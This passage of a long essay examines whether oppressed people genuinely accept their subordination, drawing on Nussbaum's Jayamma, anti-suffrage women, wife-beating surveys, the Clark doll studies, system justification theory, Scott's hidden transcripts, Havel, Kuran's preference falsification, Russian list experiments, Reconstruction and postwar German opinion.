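The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach, wrote about a brick carrier named Jayamma in *Women and Human Development* (2000). At the kiln in Kerala, in south India, where Jayamma worked, women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. In Nussbaum's account, Jayamma did not protest, because she knew that this was how things were and would be, and she seemed not to feel that anyone was wronging her.

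Elster would ask how Jayamma came to this state of mind. If her wish for fair pay faded without her noticing, she resembles the fox. If she decided not to upset herself over something she couldn't change, that was character planning. Nussbaum's description sounds more like character planning, and Jayamma never claimed that the men's jobs were worthless.

Nussbaum thinks this question misses the point, because many unconscious adjustments do no harm. A child who wants to fly like a bird is better off giving up the wish. She therefore compares what people have come to accept with a list of things everyone should be able to have, including health, bodily safety and work on equal terms. By that standard, Jayamma's acquiescence is a bad guide to policy, whatever its history. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that the list conflicts with many wishes women have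 had for themselves. She answers that a government should guarantee the opportunities and leave people free to decline them.

In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) finds that answer inadequate because a state can leave people alone and still treat their idea of a good life as a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raised a similar objection on behalf of disabled people. Many of them say their lives are going well without some ability on the list, and it would be insulting to explain this away as making the best of a tragedy.

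Serene Khader tried to keep a standard like Nussbaum's without insulting the people it is applied to. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defined adaptive preferences as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that they might change if they examined them and lived in better conditions. This definition doesn't imply that the person is irrational or unfree. Khader also thinks that people can lose their sense of what they deserve in some parts of life and keep it in others. Khader would ask Jayamma what she thought of her wage before deciding that anything was wrong with her preferences. If Jayamma wanted more but saw no way to get it, the kiln would need to change. If she thought that men deserved more, an outsider could discuss that with her, as with any reasonable adult who may be mistaken.

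*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) denies that Jayamma had come to want less. For Baber, to prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it, given the relevant information. A person can have that disposition without craving the thing. Baber argues that Jayamma most preferred a better job, then the bad job without anger, then the bad job with anger. She couldn't get a better job, so she judged her chances from what happened to women like her and settled for the second option. Baber adds that Nussbaum was speculating about Jayamma's view of her rights, because Nussbaum and Jayamma had never discussed it.

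The case of Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, shows that such a calculation can be reasonable but mistaken. She stayed with a violent husband because she expected to be homeless without him. When she did leave, her family took her in, against custom, and she did not go back to him. Baber contrasts her with the hostages of the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, one of whom asked the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages' values had changed, so they did not eagerly accept the chance to be rescued.

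In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dale Dorsey (2018) takes no position on whether preferences like Jayamma's are a problem, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive, since the child who gives up flying has adapted too. Anyone who objects to Jayamma's acceptance of low pay must therefore say what is wrong with it, perhaps that it is bad for her or that she has false beliefs about what women are worth. That objection would be just as good if she had always held the same view.

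Dorsey seems right about the ethics. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* makes a compatible point, distinguishing preferences that mislead us about someone's interests from those that mislead us about what she is owed. A widow who gives her food to her children may be doing exactly what she most wants, but her hunger still deserves as much attention as a man's. By the same reasoning, we can conclude that the kiln underpaid Jayamma without finding a flaw in her mind.

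For a historian of domination, though, the origin of a preference matters because it affects what people will do when conditions change. Nussbaum met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, who had no clean water and did not seem angry about it. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they pressed local officials for water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme changed entrenched preferences. Baber thinks it told the women what they could get, and doubts that they had ever liked being malnourished. Baber's reading fits better, because people who act once they learn of a way out behave more like people who were resigned to their situation than people who believed in it.

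But Baber makes her argument easier by defining preferences as what people would choose if they were well informed. This is close to Lukes's definition of real interests and has the same weakness, since almost any quiet victim then counts as having wanted freedom all along. Her better evidence is that Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh acted when they saw a chance, though Jayamma never got one.

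### Women who campaigned against the vote

Jayamma did not protest, but thousands of American and British women organised against giving women the vote. Massachusetts had let women vote for school committees since 1879. In November 1895 it held an advisory vote on letting them vote in all town and city elections, and women who qualified for school elections could take part. The Massachusetts Association Opposed to the Further Extension of Suffrage to Women had formed that spring. As the campaign went on, opponents advised women who agreed with them not to vote.

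According to the *History of Woman Suffrage*, which leading suffragists edited, men rejected the proposal by 186,976 votes to 86,970. Women approved it by 22,204 to 861, or 96 per cent. Anti-suffragists estimated that about 575,000 women could have registered, which would mean that only 4 per cent of them voted. Each side could therefore cite the women's vote in its favor.

Neither figure measures what most women thought. A woman who stayed at home may have opposed the change, followed the advice to abstain, disliked quarrelling with her husband, or seen no point in registering for a vote with no legal force. Many women still stayed at home after they won the vote nationally. The political scientists Kevin Corder and Christina Wolbrecht estimate that about 36 per cent of women voted in the ten states they studied in 1920, compared with 68 per cent of men. Women could legally vote by then,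 so habit, local rules and their neighbours' views probably mattered more.

The women who led the campaign against suffrage were defending an arrangement that benefited them, so they are poor examples of adaptive preferences. The sociologist Susan Marshall's *Splintered Sisterhood* (1997) shows that many belonged to rich and well-connected families. They ran charities, sat on public boards and had social access to governors. Suffrage would have given each of them one vote, the same as their servants. They made speeches, lobbied legislators and edited a newspaper, even though they were arguing that women belonged at home.

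The English social researcher Beatrice Potter, later Beatrice Webb, signed an appeal by women against women's suffrage in 1889 and publicly changed her mind in 1906. She explained in her memoirs that she had never personally suffered the disadvantages of being a woman. Her mistake came from a comfort that kiln workers did not have.

### When women say that a beating is justified

The broadest evidence that women accept their own mistreatment comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover women in dozens of poorer countries. Interviewers ask whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife if, for example, she goes out without telling him, neglects the children, argues, refuses sex or burns the food. In Zambia's survey of 2001–02, 79 per cent of women said he was justified if she went out without permission, 61 per cent if she refused sex and 45 per cent if she cooked badly.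 Baber quotes a 2015 global summary reporting that in 19 countries at least a third of women agreed.

The question may not reliably measure whether women approve of wife-beating. Baber suspects that many women describe the local rules without endorsing them, as someone might say that a driver "should" pay a fine. A woman who has known only those rules may not distinguish between describing and endorsing them. Sidney Ruth Schuler and her colleagues found this kind of confusion between personal opinion and what people generally think when they asked villagers in Bangladesh how they understood such questions. In rural Uganda, Alexander Tsai and colleagues randomly added details to the usual questions. People were more willing to accept a beating if the wife had broken a rule on purpose, and less willing if she could not help it. The standard question omits such details, so each woman has to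 imagine the circumstances herself.

Survey results also depend on wording. The World Values Survey asks people to rate wife-beating from 1, never justifiable, to 10, always justifiable. Anyone who picks 2 can be counted as saying it is sometimes justified, which probably helps explain the figure of 96 per cent that Baber quotes for women in Rwanda. The 2010 Demographic and Health Survey found 56 per cent there.

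These doubts lower the numbers, but not to zero. Women who merely report a rule are still saying they expect others to enforce it, and some of them surely agree with it. Their answers can also change quickly. Baber cites figures showing that acceptance of beating fell from 44 to 21 per cent in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39 to 10 per cent in Benin. Secondary schooling and household wealth predicted disapproval of beating better than paid work did, and in the Kenyan scholarship experiment, schooling reduced acceptance among girls who had not been selected for their opinions.

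Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found in *The Power of TV* (2009) that after cable television reached villages in India, women there said it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in fewer situations than before, while answers changed less in villages without cable. The programmes mostly showed city families in which women worked and went out freely. The new viewers may also have learned which answers sound modern to an interviewer. Either way, they had learned that other people lived by different rules. If their earlier answers had expressed a deep conviction about what women deserve, watching soap operas would probably not have changed them.

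### The Clarks' dolls

Internalized oppression should be easiest to see in children, who have little practice hiding what they think. Kenneth and Mamie Clark, two black American psychologists, published the best-known test in 1947. They showed 253 black children between three and seven years old four dolls that differed only in colour, and asked them for the one they would like to play with, the nice one, the one that looked bad, and finally the one that looked like them. Two-thirds wanted to play with a white doll, and 59 per cent said a brown one looked bad. Some children became upset at the last question, and a few ran out of the room.

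Kenneth Clark repeated the test with 16 children in Clarendon County, South Carolina, and testified about it in one of the lawsuits that led to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). In that decision, the Supreme Court held that segregated schools give black children a feeling of inferiority, and cited Clark's work in a footnote.

The Clarks' figures were awkward evidence against segregation. About half of the children came from segregated nurseries and schools in Arkansas, and the rest from mixed ones in Springfield, Massachusetts. In the North, 71 per cent said the brown doll looked bad, compared with 49 per cent in the South. The social theorist Ernest van den Haag argued that, by Clark's logic, segregation did children good. Clark replied that the southern children had come to accept their inferior status as a fact. On that reading, both disliking the brown doll and being calm about it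 would be signs of damage.

Black children in Springfield had white classmates and teachers, while those in Little Rock had black classmates and teachers. The comparison is inconclusive because the two groups differed in more than their schools. It may still fit what Fanon described in Martinique, where the people closest to French culture were the most likely to see themselves as the French saw them.

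Later researchers doubted that children's choice of doll shows how they feel about themselves. In 1976 the psychologist W. Curtis Banks reviewed such studies and found that in most of them, black children's choices were close to chance. When Joseph Hraba and Geoffrey Grant repeated the test in Lincoln, Nebraska, in 1969, about 70 per cent of the black children wanted to play with a black doll. The civil rights movement's message that black is beautiful may explain this, but the Lincoln children also had many white schoolmates. In 2000 Bernadette Gray-Little and Adam Hafdahl reviewed 261 comparisons and found that black Americans scored slightly higher on self-esteem than white Americans.

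The doll studies are fairly good evidence that black children in the 1940s had noticed which colour their society valued, but much weaker evidence that they shared that judgement. A child can know that white dolls cost more, appear in more advertisements and belong to richer children without thinking badly of herself. Most of the children in the studies picked the brown doll as the one that looked like them.

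### Do the worst off defend the system most?

In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji offered a general theory of why people might think badly of their own group. They argued that besides wanting to think well of themselves and their group, people want to believe the social order is fair. They called this motive system justification. Believing that the order is fair makes life feel more predictable and less threatening. A rich man can satisfy all three wishes at once. A poor man who thinks society is fair has to explain why he is poor, and he can do so by thinking badly of people like himself.

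Jost tested part of this with Yale students in a study published in 1997. Each student wrote down thoughts on a topic and then said how much pay the work deserved. The women asked for about 18 per cent less than the men, although independent judges saw no difference in quality. This looks like Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, though these women had far more options. But they may not have thought less of their work. If women they knew earned less for similar jobs, they may have named the going rate, just as Baber thinks Jayamma judged her prospects by other women's.

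In 2003, Jost and three colleagues made the bolder argument that if the badly off have more to explain away, they have a stronger need to believe the social order is fair, and so would sometimes defend it more than the people it favours. In American surveys, they found that people on low incomes were more likely than others to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard. Poor people and black Americans were also more willing to accept limits on criticising the government.

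In 2013 Mark Brandt tested the claim far more widely, using data on more than 150,000 people from American election studies, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. He compared trust in government and confidence in institutions across income, education, class, race and sex, and found no consistent pattern. Most differences were close to zero, and people of higher status were often more trusting. In 2018 Salvador Vargas-Salfate and colleagues surveyed almost 15,000 people in 19 countries and also found little sign that poorer people justified the system more.

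Trust in a government is a crude measure of belief in a whole social order. Jost has replied that his theory never required the worst off to be the strongest defenders of the system everywhere, only that they share everyone else's motive to defend it and that under some conditions this motive outweighs others. This is reasonable, but it gives up the theory's most surprising prediction, and the theory is now compatible with poor people either supporting the system or resenting it. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argue that no separate motive is needed, because poor people may support a system in the hope of rising in it or out of pride in their country.

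In a 2020 Chinese study, Weiwei Li and colleagues found that people with less income and education tended to defend the system more, as Jost and his colleagues had predicted, but so did people who thought of themselves as standing higher in society. The link between status and defending the system therefore ran in opposite directions for the two measures. People with little schooling in China have also had fewer chances to read anything the censors dislike, so the first result could come from a lack of information rather than a need to explain away their poverty.

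## Pretended consent

Jost and his critics both relied on what people told interviewers. A poor man who says large pay differences are necessary may believe it, or he may be giving the answer he thinks a respectable person gives. The American political scientist James Scott suspected that the weak usually told the powerful what they were expected to say. In his view, most of the consent historians have found among slaves, serfs and peasants was a performance for people who could punish them.

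### Public and hidden transcripts

Around 1979 Scott spent fourteen months in a Malaysian rice-growing village of about seventy households, which he called Sedaka. Farmers there had begun growing two crops a year in 1972, and the rich had grown richer. In 1976 combine harvesters arrived and eliminated two-thirds of the wage work open to smallholders and landless labourers. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes how the poor kept up "a carefully calculated conformity" in front of the rich, then gossiped about their stinginess and gave them rude nicknames behind their backs. Scott noticed that he behaved in much the same way, because as a guest he had to keep his opinions to himself for months.

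He turned this into a general theory in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). The public transcript is what rulers and subordinates say and do in each other's presence. The hidden transcript is what subordinates say about their rulers when they cannot hear. According to a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, slaves could speak in the slave quarters the anger they "must normally choke back" in front of their owners. Since owners wrote most of the records, historians mostly read the public transcript, in which slaves seem to agree with their masters.

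One of Scott's examples is Aggy, a cook in Virginia whom the family's white governess, Mary Livermore, knew as quiet and respectful. The master beat Aggy's daughter over a theft, and after he left, Aggy told Livermore that a day was coming when white people's blood would run like a river. Livermore published the story decades later, after she had become an opponent of slavery, and she may have improved the wording. But she had lived in the same house as Aggy and had seen no sign of this anger until then.

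Scott saw a strong and a weak claim in Gaventa's study of the Appalachian valley, which correspond to what he called the thick and thin versions of false consciousness. In the thick version subordinates believe their position is just, and in the thin version they believe only that it is unavoidable. He rejected the thick version and thought even the thin one was overstated. People who have never seen another social order can still imagine their own turned upside down, as in the popular woodcuts of a serf on horseback with his lord leading the horse. Scott's own theory, which he called "paper-thin", allowed for real acceptance only in rare conditions. Young men may accept the rule of elders because they expect to be elders themselves one day. People may also accept their rulers if the authorities watch them so closely that they can never talk to one another, which is roughly how Elkins had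 imagined the plantation.

The woodcuts are weak evidence against the thin version. A serf who was resigned to his place could still laugh at a picture of a lord leading a horse because he thought it would never happen.

Scott also doubted that Russian peasants sincerely held their most famous belief, that wicked nobles were deceiving a good tsar. In 1861 Alexander II abolished serfdom on terms that disappointed the serfs. At Bezdna, a peasant named Anton Petrov announced that the tsar had granted full freedom and that the nobles were hiding it. Thousands gathered, and soldiers shot dozens of them. Scott, drawing on the historian Daniel Field, pointed out that the belief was useful to peasants because it let them refuse to work for their lord and still claim to be loyal subjects. But the crowd would not hand Petrov over even when the soldiers were about to fire, so some of them probably believed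 him.

### Everyday resistance

Scott's *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989) lists ways weak people resist without rebelling, such as working slowly, pilfering, poaching, deserting and pretending not to understand. His best case is the Islamic tithe in Malaysia, a tenth of the harvest. Farmers gave it voluntarily and locally until 1960, when the provincial authorities took over the collection and required farmers to register their land and yields. Many did not register, or under-reported their crop, or delivered rice that was damp or full of straw and stones. In a local sample, the authorities received less than a fifth of what the law required, though nobody rioted or even sent a petition.

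Most of the farmers still gave tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers, which suggests that they objected to the official tithe in particular and did not simply want to keep their rice. None of the grain collected through the official tithe had ever come back to the village to help the poor. The farmers could safely evade it because the ruling party needed their votes.

Many small evasions can add up to a large effect. Scott cites an estimate that as many as 250,000 white men deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription, many of them poor farmers who saw no reason to fight so that others could keep slaves. In Hungary, peasants concealed so much land from the Communist authorities that by 1954 about 1.3 million acres were missing from the records. Soviet peasants also hid or destroyed their grain in 1929 and 1930, but Stalin was prepared to let them starve.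 He forced them onto collective farms, and by Scott's conservative estimate ten million people died.

### When is a theft a protest?

Scott counted Genovese and the historian Eric Hobsbawm among his critics, who thought such acts were only ways of coping. He answered that open revolt was often suicidal, so a historian who counts only open revolt is measuring how harsh the repression was.

It is harder to say what does *not* count as resistance. Scott's definition requires that people intend to resist, yet people who resist quietly hide their intentions. He therefore inferred intention when a practice was well established, popular culture approved of it and protest was dangerous. Evasion of the tithe clearly meets these conditions. Razak, the poorest man in Sedaka, is a harder case. Richer villagers complained that he took wages in advance and then did not turn up for work. He also sold the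 same boards, which officials had provided for repairing his house, to two different neighbours. Keeping a rich man's wages might count as resistance, while cheating a neighbour does not, but Razak may have done both because he was hungry.

Timothy Mitchell (1990), in *Everyday metaphors of power*, objected to Scott's whole picture of power, in which rulers either coerce people's bodies or persuade their minds. In Scott's account, the poor of Sedaka obeyed outwardly but kept their minds free. Mitchell replied that if they limited themselves to gossip and petty theft because they thought their exploitation was inevitable, they were living under hegemony, even if they insulted the landlords in private.

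Mitchell's objection has force against Scott's larger claims, because people can despise a landlord without hoping to be rid of him. But cautious and resigned people behave alike while protest is dangerous, and the evidence from Sedaka alone can't distinguish them. Scott's own account also gives Mitchell some support. He wrote that gossip in the village made sense only because rich and poor shared standards of decent behaviour, and that they disputed who had broken them. Like the slaves in Genovese's account, the poor mostly accused the rich of failing in their duties.

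Hidden transcripts need to be read as carefully as public ones, because people may pretend in front of their equals too. A slave who was fond of his master, for example, had good reason to keep quiet about it in the quarters.

In *Interview with James C. Scott* (Scott and Vinthagen, 2020), Scott later described how villagers in Le Chambon, France, came to believe in sheltering Jews during the Second World War. When the pastors asked families whether they would hide Jews, most refused out of fear for their children. When the pastors' wives then arrived with actual refugees, most agreed, and after doing it once they went on helping. Scott concluded that helping had convinced them, rather than the other way around. If that is how people work, years of acting out deference might also leave some of them believing in it.

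### The greengrocer's sign

*The Power of the Powerless* (Havel, 1978) examines this effect of pretending on the person who pretends. Václav Havel was a Czech playwright and a founder of Charter 77, a group that called on Czechoslovakia's Communist government to respect human rights. He imagined a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window among the onions and carrots. The greengrocer has never thought about uniting the workers. He displays the sign because head office sent it with the vegetables, everyone else displays one, and he could get into trouble if he refused. By displaying it, he shows his superiors, and anyone who might inform on him, that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace.

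Havel then argued that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying he was afraid and therefore obedient. He can display the official slogan without shame because he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. So he hides his fear from himself as well as from his customers, whereas Scott's gossiping villagers had no need to deceive themselves.

Nobody reads the greengrocer's sign. A woman who shops there may have hung a similar one in her office an hour earlier and forgotten it. But together the signs remind everyone what others are doing and what the authorities expect, so each person who puts one up makes it harder for the next to refuse. Havel concluded that the line between rulers and ruled ran through each person. Williams notes in *The Greengrocer's Kin* that the figure of the powerless man who shares responsibility for an unjust system recurs in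 Havel's writing.

If the greengrocer takes the sign down, he loses his post and part of his pay, and his children may not get into university. The people who punish him mostly want to stay out of trouble themselves. Havel thought even one such refusal threatened the whole system, because it showed everyone that they were living a lie. That seems too hopeful. Fewer than 2,000 people signed Charter 77 in twelve years, and the government stayed in power until 1989.

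### Propaganda that nobody is meant to believe

The American political scientist Lisa Wedeen found a more extreme version of the greengrocer's sign in Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000. Officials called Assad the country's "premier pharmacist". In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), Wedeen argued that Syrians, including the officials, did not believe such claims, and that the regime only required them to act as if they did. Each parade and slogan showed that the government could make people say absurd things, and made everyone who took part an accomplice.

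Wedeen tells of an officer who ordered soldiers to recount their dreams. Each claimed to have had a splendid dream about the president, until one said that he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. His superiors beat and discharged him. He later explained that his mother stood for his country. The soldiers understood what they were expected to say, and they could be punished for saying something else. Assad's forces had killed thousands of people while crushing a revolt in Hama in 1982, so it is hard to tell how much obedience the cult added to what fear already produced.

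Haifeng Huang, a political scientist who studies China, tried to measure such an effect. In his survey of Chinese students, published in 2015, those who knew more of the government's propaganda were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong enough to keep control and less willing to take part in dissent. The survey can't show that the propaganda made them cautious, because cautious students may also study political slogans harder. Huang dealt with this problem better in an experiment published in 2018, in which crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest.

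### Kuran's ten people

Preference falsification means responding to social or political pressure by publicly stating a view one does not hold. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why major revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

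Kuran gives each person a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he will join in. Someone with a threshold of 0 protests alone, and someone with a threshold of 100 never starts. Suppose that a country has ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person with a threshold of 0 protests, so 10 per cent of the population is protesting. Everyone else will join only if at least 20 per cent already are, so the protest stops at one person.

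Suppose that one of the two people at 20 becomes slightly braver or angrier, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins the first protester, which makes 20 per cent. That brings out the other person at 20, which makes 30 per cent and brings out the person at 30, and so on up to the person at 80. Nine people are now protesting, and only the person at 100 stays at home.

The other nine have the same thresholds as before, so a pollster who could measure everyone's opinion would have found almost no change. A small change does not always matter, though. If the remaining person with a threshold of 20 per cent had needed 30 instead, the protest would have stopped at two. An observer who saw only one protester in each country could not tell which was close to revolution, and neither could the people who live there.

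Among other things, the model leaves out that people care more about what their friends and workmates do than about a national percentage. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) complains that popular explanations of the Arab Spring left out important parts of the early threshold models. The model is also hard to refute. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so its supporters can explain any outcome afterwards by assuming that the thresholds were close together or that there was a gap between them.

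### Eastern Europe in 1989

*Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the fall of Communism in Eastern Europe, argues that people there had given governments they privately despised "an aura of invincibility". Several events in 1989 lowered people's thresholds, meaning how large the opposition had to be before they would join it. Mikhail Gorbachev let it be known that Soviet troops would not rescue the region's governments. The trade union Solidarity won Poland's partly free elections in June, and Hungary opened its border to the West. Several thousand people marched in Leipzig in late September. About 70,000 marched there on 9 October, the police did not shoot, and two weeks later more than 200,000 marched. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Students marched in Prague eight days later, and by the end of December Havel was president.

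In a survey Kuran cites, taken a few months after the Wall fell, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. We would expect this if people had been hiding their opinions from one another.

Kuran's model fits East Germany and Czechoslovakia better than Poland. Solidarity had organised openly in 1980 and 1981, and The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* points out that it led a series of crippling strikes the year before its election victory. Poles therefore already knew before 1989 that their neighbours disliked the government. An essay in The New York Review of Books remarks that everyone has a favourite cause of 1989, from the Polish pope to the Hungarian reform Communists who opened the border. Kuran's model can treat all of these as lowering thresholds, but it can't determine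 which mattered most.

The crowds also don't show how many people had secretly opposed Communism beforehand. Kuran argues that people who join a revolution late describe themselves as long-standing opponents, according to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, from Utopia, You Are Standing in It! Some of those who marched in late October may have been pretending to oppose Communism.

Kuran also thought that pretence could turn into belief over time. According to Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of his 1995 book on preference falsification, private opinion gradually moves against ideas that people dare not express. Someone who has never heard anyone call caste unjust may never think of the idea. La Boétie had made a similar point about children born to parents already under a tyrant.

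### Asking without making people answer

A list experiment tries to let people who would lie to an interviewer tell the truth without exposing themselves. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless items, and the other gets the same list plus the sensitive item. Each person says only how many items apply to him, not which ones. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference between their average answers estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

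In January 2015, researchers asked about 1,600 Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. Those who saw three names supported 1.11 on average, and those who saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016) concluded that his ratings were largely sincere.

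The same team repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, and this time the lists put Putin's support far below the direct answers. But they had also run lists for people whom few Russians had any reason to lie about. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, give these results, among others:

| Per cent who support | When | Asked directly | From the list |
|---|---|---|---|
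| Putin | January 2015 | 86 | 81 |
| Fidel Castro | 2015 | 60 | 51 |
| Fidel Castro | March 2021 | 56 | 34 |
| Leonid Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61 | 39 |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69 | 46 to 48 |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84 | 63 |
| Fidel Castro | June 2022 | 54 | 40 |

Hardly anyone in Russia in 2021 can have been afraid to admit disliking Castro, who had died in 2016. The likelier explanation is that respondents undercount when a list gets longer, which lowers the estimate for anyone whose name is added. The researchers call this artificial deflation. They judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, though they can't rule out some pretence. Their estimates are also imprecise, and the figure of 81 per cent, for example, could plausibly have been anything from 70 to 91.

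Their results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom the government had just jailed, are the best sign that some Russians were hiding their views. In March 2021, 22 per cent said directly that they supported him, and the list method put his support at 23 per cent. If lists generally understate support, his real support was probably higher than either figure.

Researchers in China have found large gaps between support for the government on direct questions and on list questions, and have treated them as evidence of fear. In an online survey published in 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower on four list questions than on direct ones. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90 per cent of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did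 so in lists. They regard the list figures as an upper limit, because some people may not trust a list either. But the gap that Robinson and Tannenberg found is only a little wider than the one for Castro and Brezhnev in Russia. Without similar tests on harmless subjects in China, nobody can say how much of it comes from fear.

List experiments are more reliable for comparing two groups that both answer lists, because the undercounting should affect both in much the same way. Noah Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues made this kind of comparison after giving some Russians information suggesting that Putin was not very popular. Support for him fell in this group, both in the lists and in direct answers, so these people seem to have changed their minds rather than just become more willing to speak. If so, Russians who praise Putin out of caution help persuade others to support him sincerely.

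## What people did when force was withdrawn

When a ruler loses the power to punish, people can act on what they think, which sometimes gives historians a better test of belief than a list experiment. The test is never clean, because another power usually moves in. The Union army replaced the slaveholders' patrols in the American South, and Allied soldiers replaced the Gestapo in Germany. In French Africa in 1958, France kept its troops in place but told voters they could choose independence if they accepted the consequences.

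### Emancipation in the American South

Many slaves left once their owners could no longer hold them, which suggests they had not believed that their owners had a right to them. By the end of the Civil War in 1865, roughly half a million had reached Union lines, and about 180,000 black men, most of them from slave states, had served in the Union army. After the Confederacy surrendered, the rest could leave too. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *After Slavery* describes reports of roads full of freed people walking long distances to look for better conditions or for relatives they had lost under slavery. On the sea islands of Georgia and South Carolina, former slaves had already taken over abandoned plantations and were planting their own first crop.

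Many others stayed and worked for their former owners, for wages that hardly improved their lives. Staying is poor evidence of loyalty, since they had no land or savings and might have had small children to feed. Once they had to pay for labour, some planters left the old and the sick to find their own food or die. This is hard to reconcile with the paternalism that Genovese thought sincere.

The Freedmen and Southern Society Project at the University of Maryland has collected more than 40,000 documents from these years. Facing South's *The Moment of Freedom* (1982) mentions a labourer cheated of his wages, a family reunited after years apart, and a child bound as an apprentice to a former owner. People mostly wrote to officials when they wanted help, so the collection must overrepresent the discontented. Even so, it is the closest thing historians have to the slaves' hidden transcript, written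 down within months of the event.

Land caused the bitterest disputes. In January 1865 General Sherman set aside a strip of the coast for freed families, and about 40,000 people had settled there by June. President Andrew Johnson then pardoned the former owners and gave most of it back. General Oliver Howard, who ran the federal Freedmen's Bureau, asked freedmen on Edisto Island, South Carolina, to forgive the landowners. In October a committee of them wrote back that Howard had lost only an arm in the war and might be able to forgive. They said they could not forgive a man who had tied one of them to a tree and whipped him, and who now refused him an empty hut unless he worked on the owner's terms.

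Freed people also left the churches where white ministers had preached obedience. Eric Foner reports in *Reconstruction* (1988) that 42,000 black Methodists worshipped alongside whites in South Carolina before the war, but only 600 did by the 1870s. Freed people raised money for teachers and built schools. When Congress let black men vote in 1867, about 735,000 registered in ten Southern states, and their turnout ranged from about 70 per cent in Georgia to 90 per cent in Virginia. People who thought they were fit only for slavery would be unlikely to do all this so soon after it ended.

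How quickly slaves left is evidence that they didn't believe slavery was right, but it doesn't show whether fear or resignation had kept them there. A slave who had hated his owner and waited for a chance would have left when the army came near, and so would one who had thought slavery permanent until he saw the soldiers.

Subordinating these people again took decades. According to the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Land and Labor, 1865*, former owners were determined to keep them dependent. Mississippi's law of late 1865 let anyone arrest a black labourer who left before his contract ended, and gave former owners first claim on children the courts apprenticed. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups murdered black voters and officeholders, and at Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, a white force killed dozens of black men, many after they had surrendered. Federal troops stopped protecting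 the Southern Republican governments in 1877, but many black men kept voting until the states stopped them with literacy tests, poll taxes and similar rules. The number of registered black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

Debt also did much to keep people dependent on landowners. Sharecroppers farmed a landlord's fields for part of the crop and usually owed him for supplies. Not Even Past, a history site, notes that the annual labour contract suited cotton badly, because the crop needed work only from April to November and landlords and workers quarrelled over the other months. By 1930 the South had more white sharecropping households than black ones, and the white families had become dependent in the same way without a doctrine of their own inferiority.

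### West Germany after 1945

Slaveholders had mostly failed to persuade the people they ruled, but the Nazis had persuaded many of theirs. From October 1945, months after the German surrender, the American military government (OMGUS) ran regular surveys in its zone, repeatedly asking whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* gives the results. The table adds two questions that the Allensbach polling institute asked later. The figures come from Güllner (2017), in *Der vergessene Wähler*, for 1955 and from Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past* for the other years.

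| Statement | Per cent who agreed |
|---|---|
| National Socialism was a good idea badly carried out | 53 (November 1945), 42 (July 1946), 55 (August 1947) |
| But for the war, Hitler would have been one of the greatest statesmen | 48 (1955), 41 (1959), 34 (1960), 30 (1961) |
| It is better for Germany to have no Jews in the country | 37 (1952), 29 (1956), 22 (1958), 18 (1963) |

Fear can't explain why Germans told interviewers between 1945 and 1947 that National Socialism had been a good idea. The occupiers were dismissing Nazis from their jobs, so a cautious German had good reason to tell the Americans it had been a bad one. Some probably did, so the true share who thought it a good idea may have been higher than the answers showed.

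But the "good idea" could mean many things. In October 1951, 40 per cent of West Germans told Allensbach that the country had been best off between 1933 and 1939, and only 2 per cent chose the years since the war. According to History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times*, much of the population associated the regime with jobs, an economic boom and order. That sounds like the villager weighing up what his lord provides. People remembered the benefits and left out those who had suffered for them.

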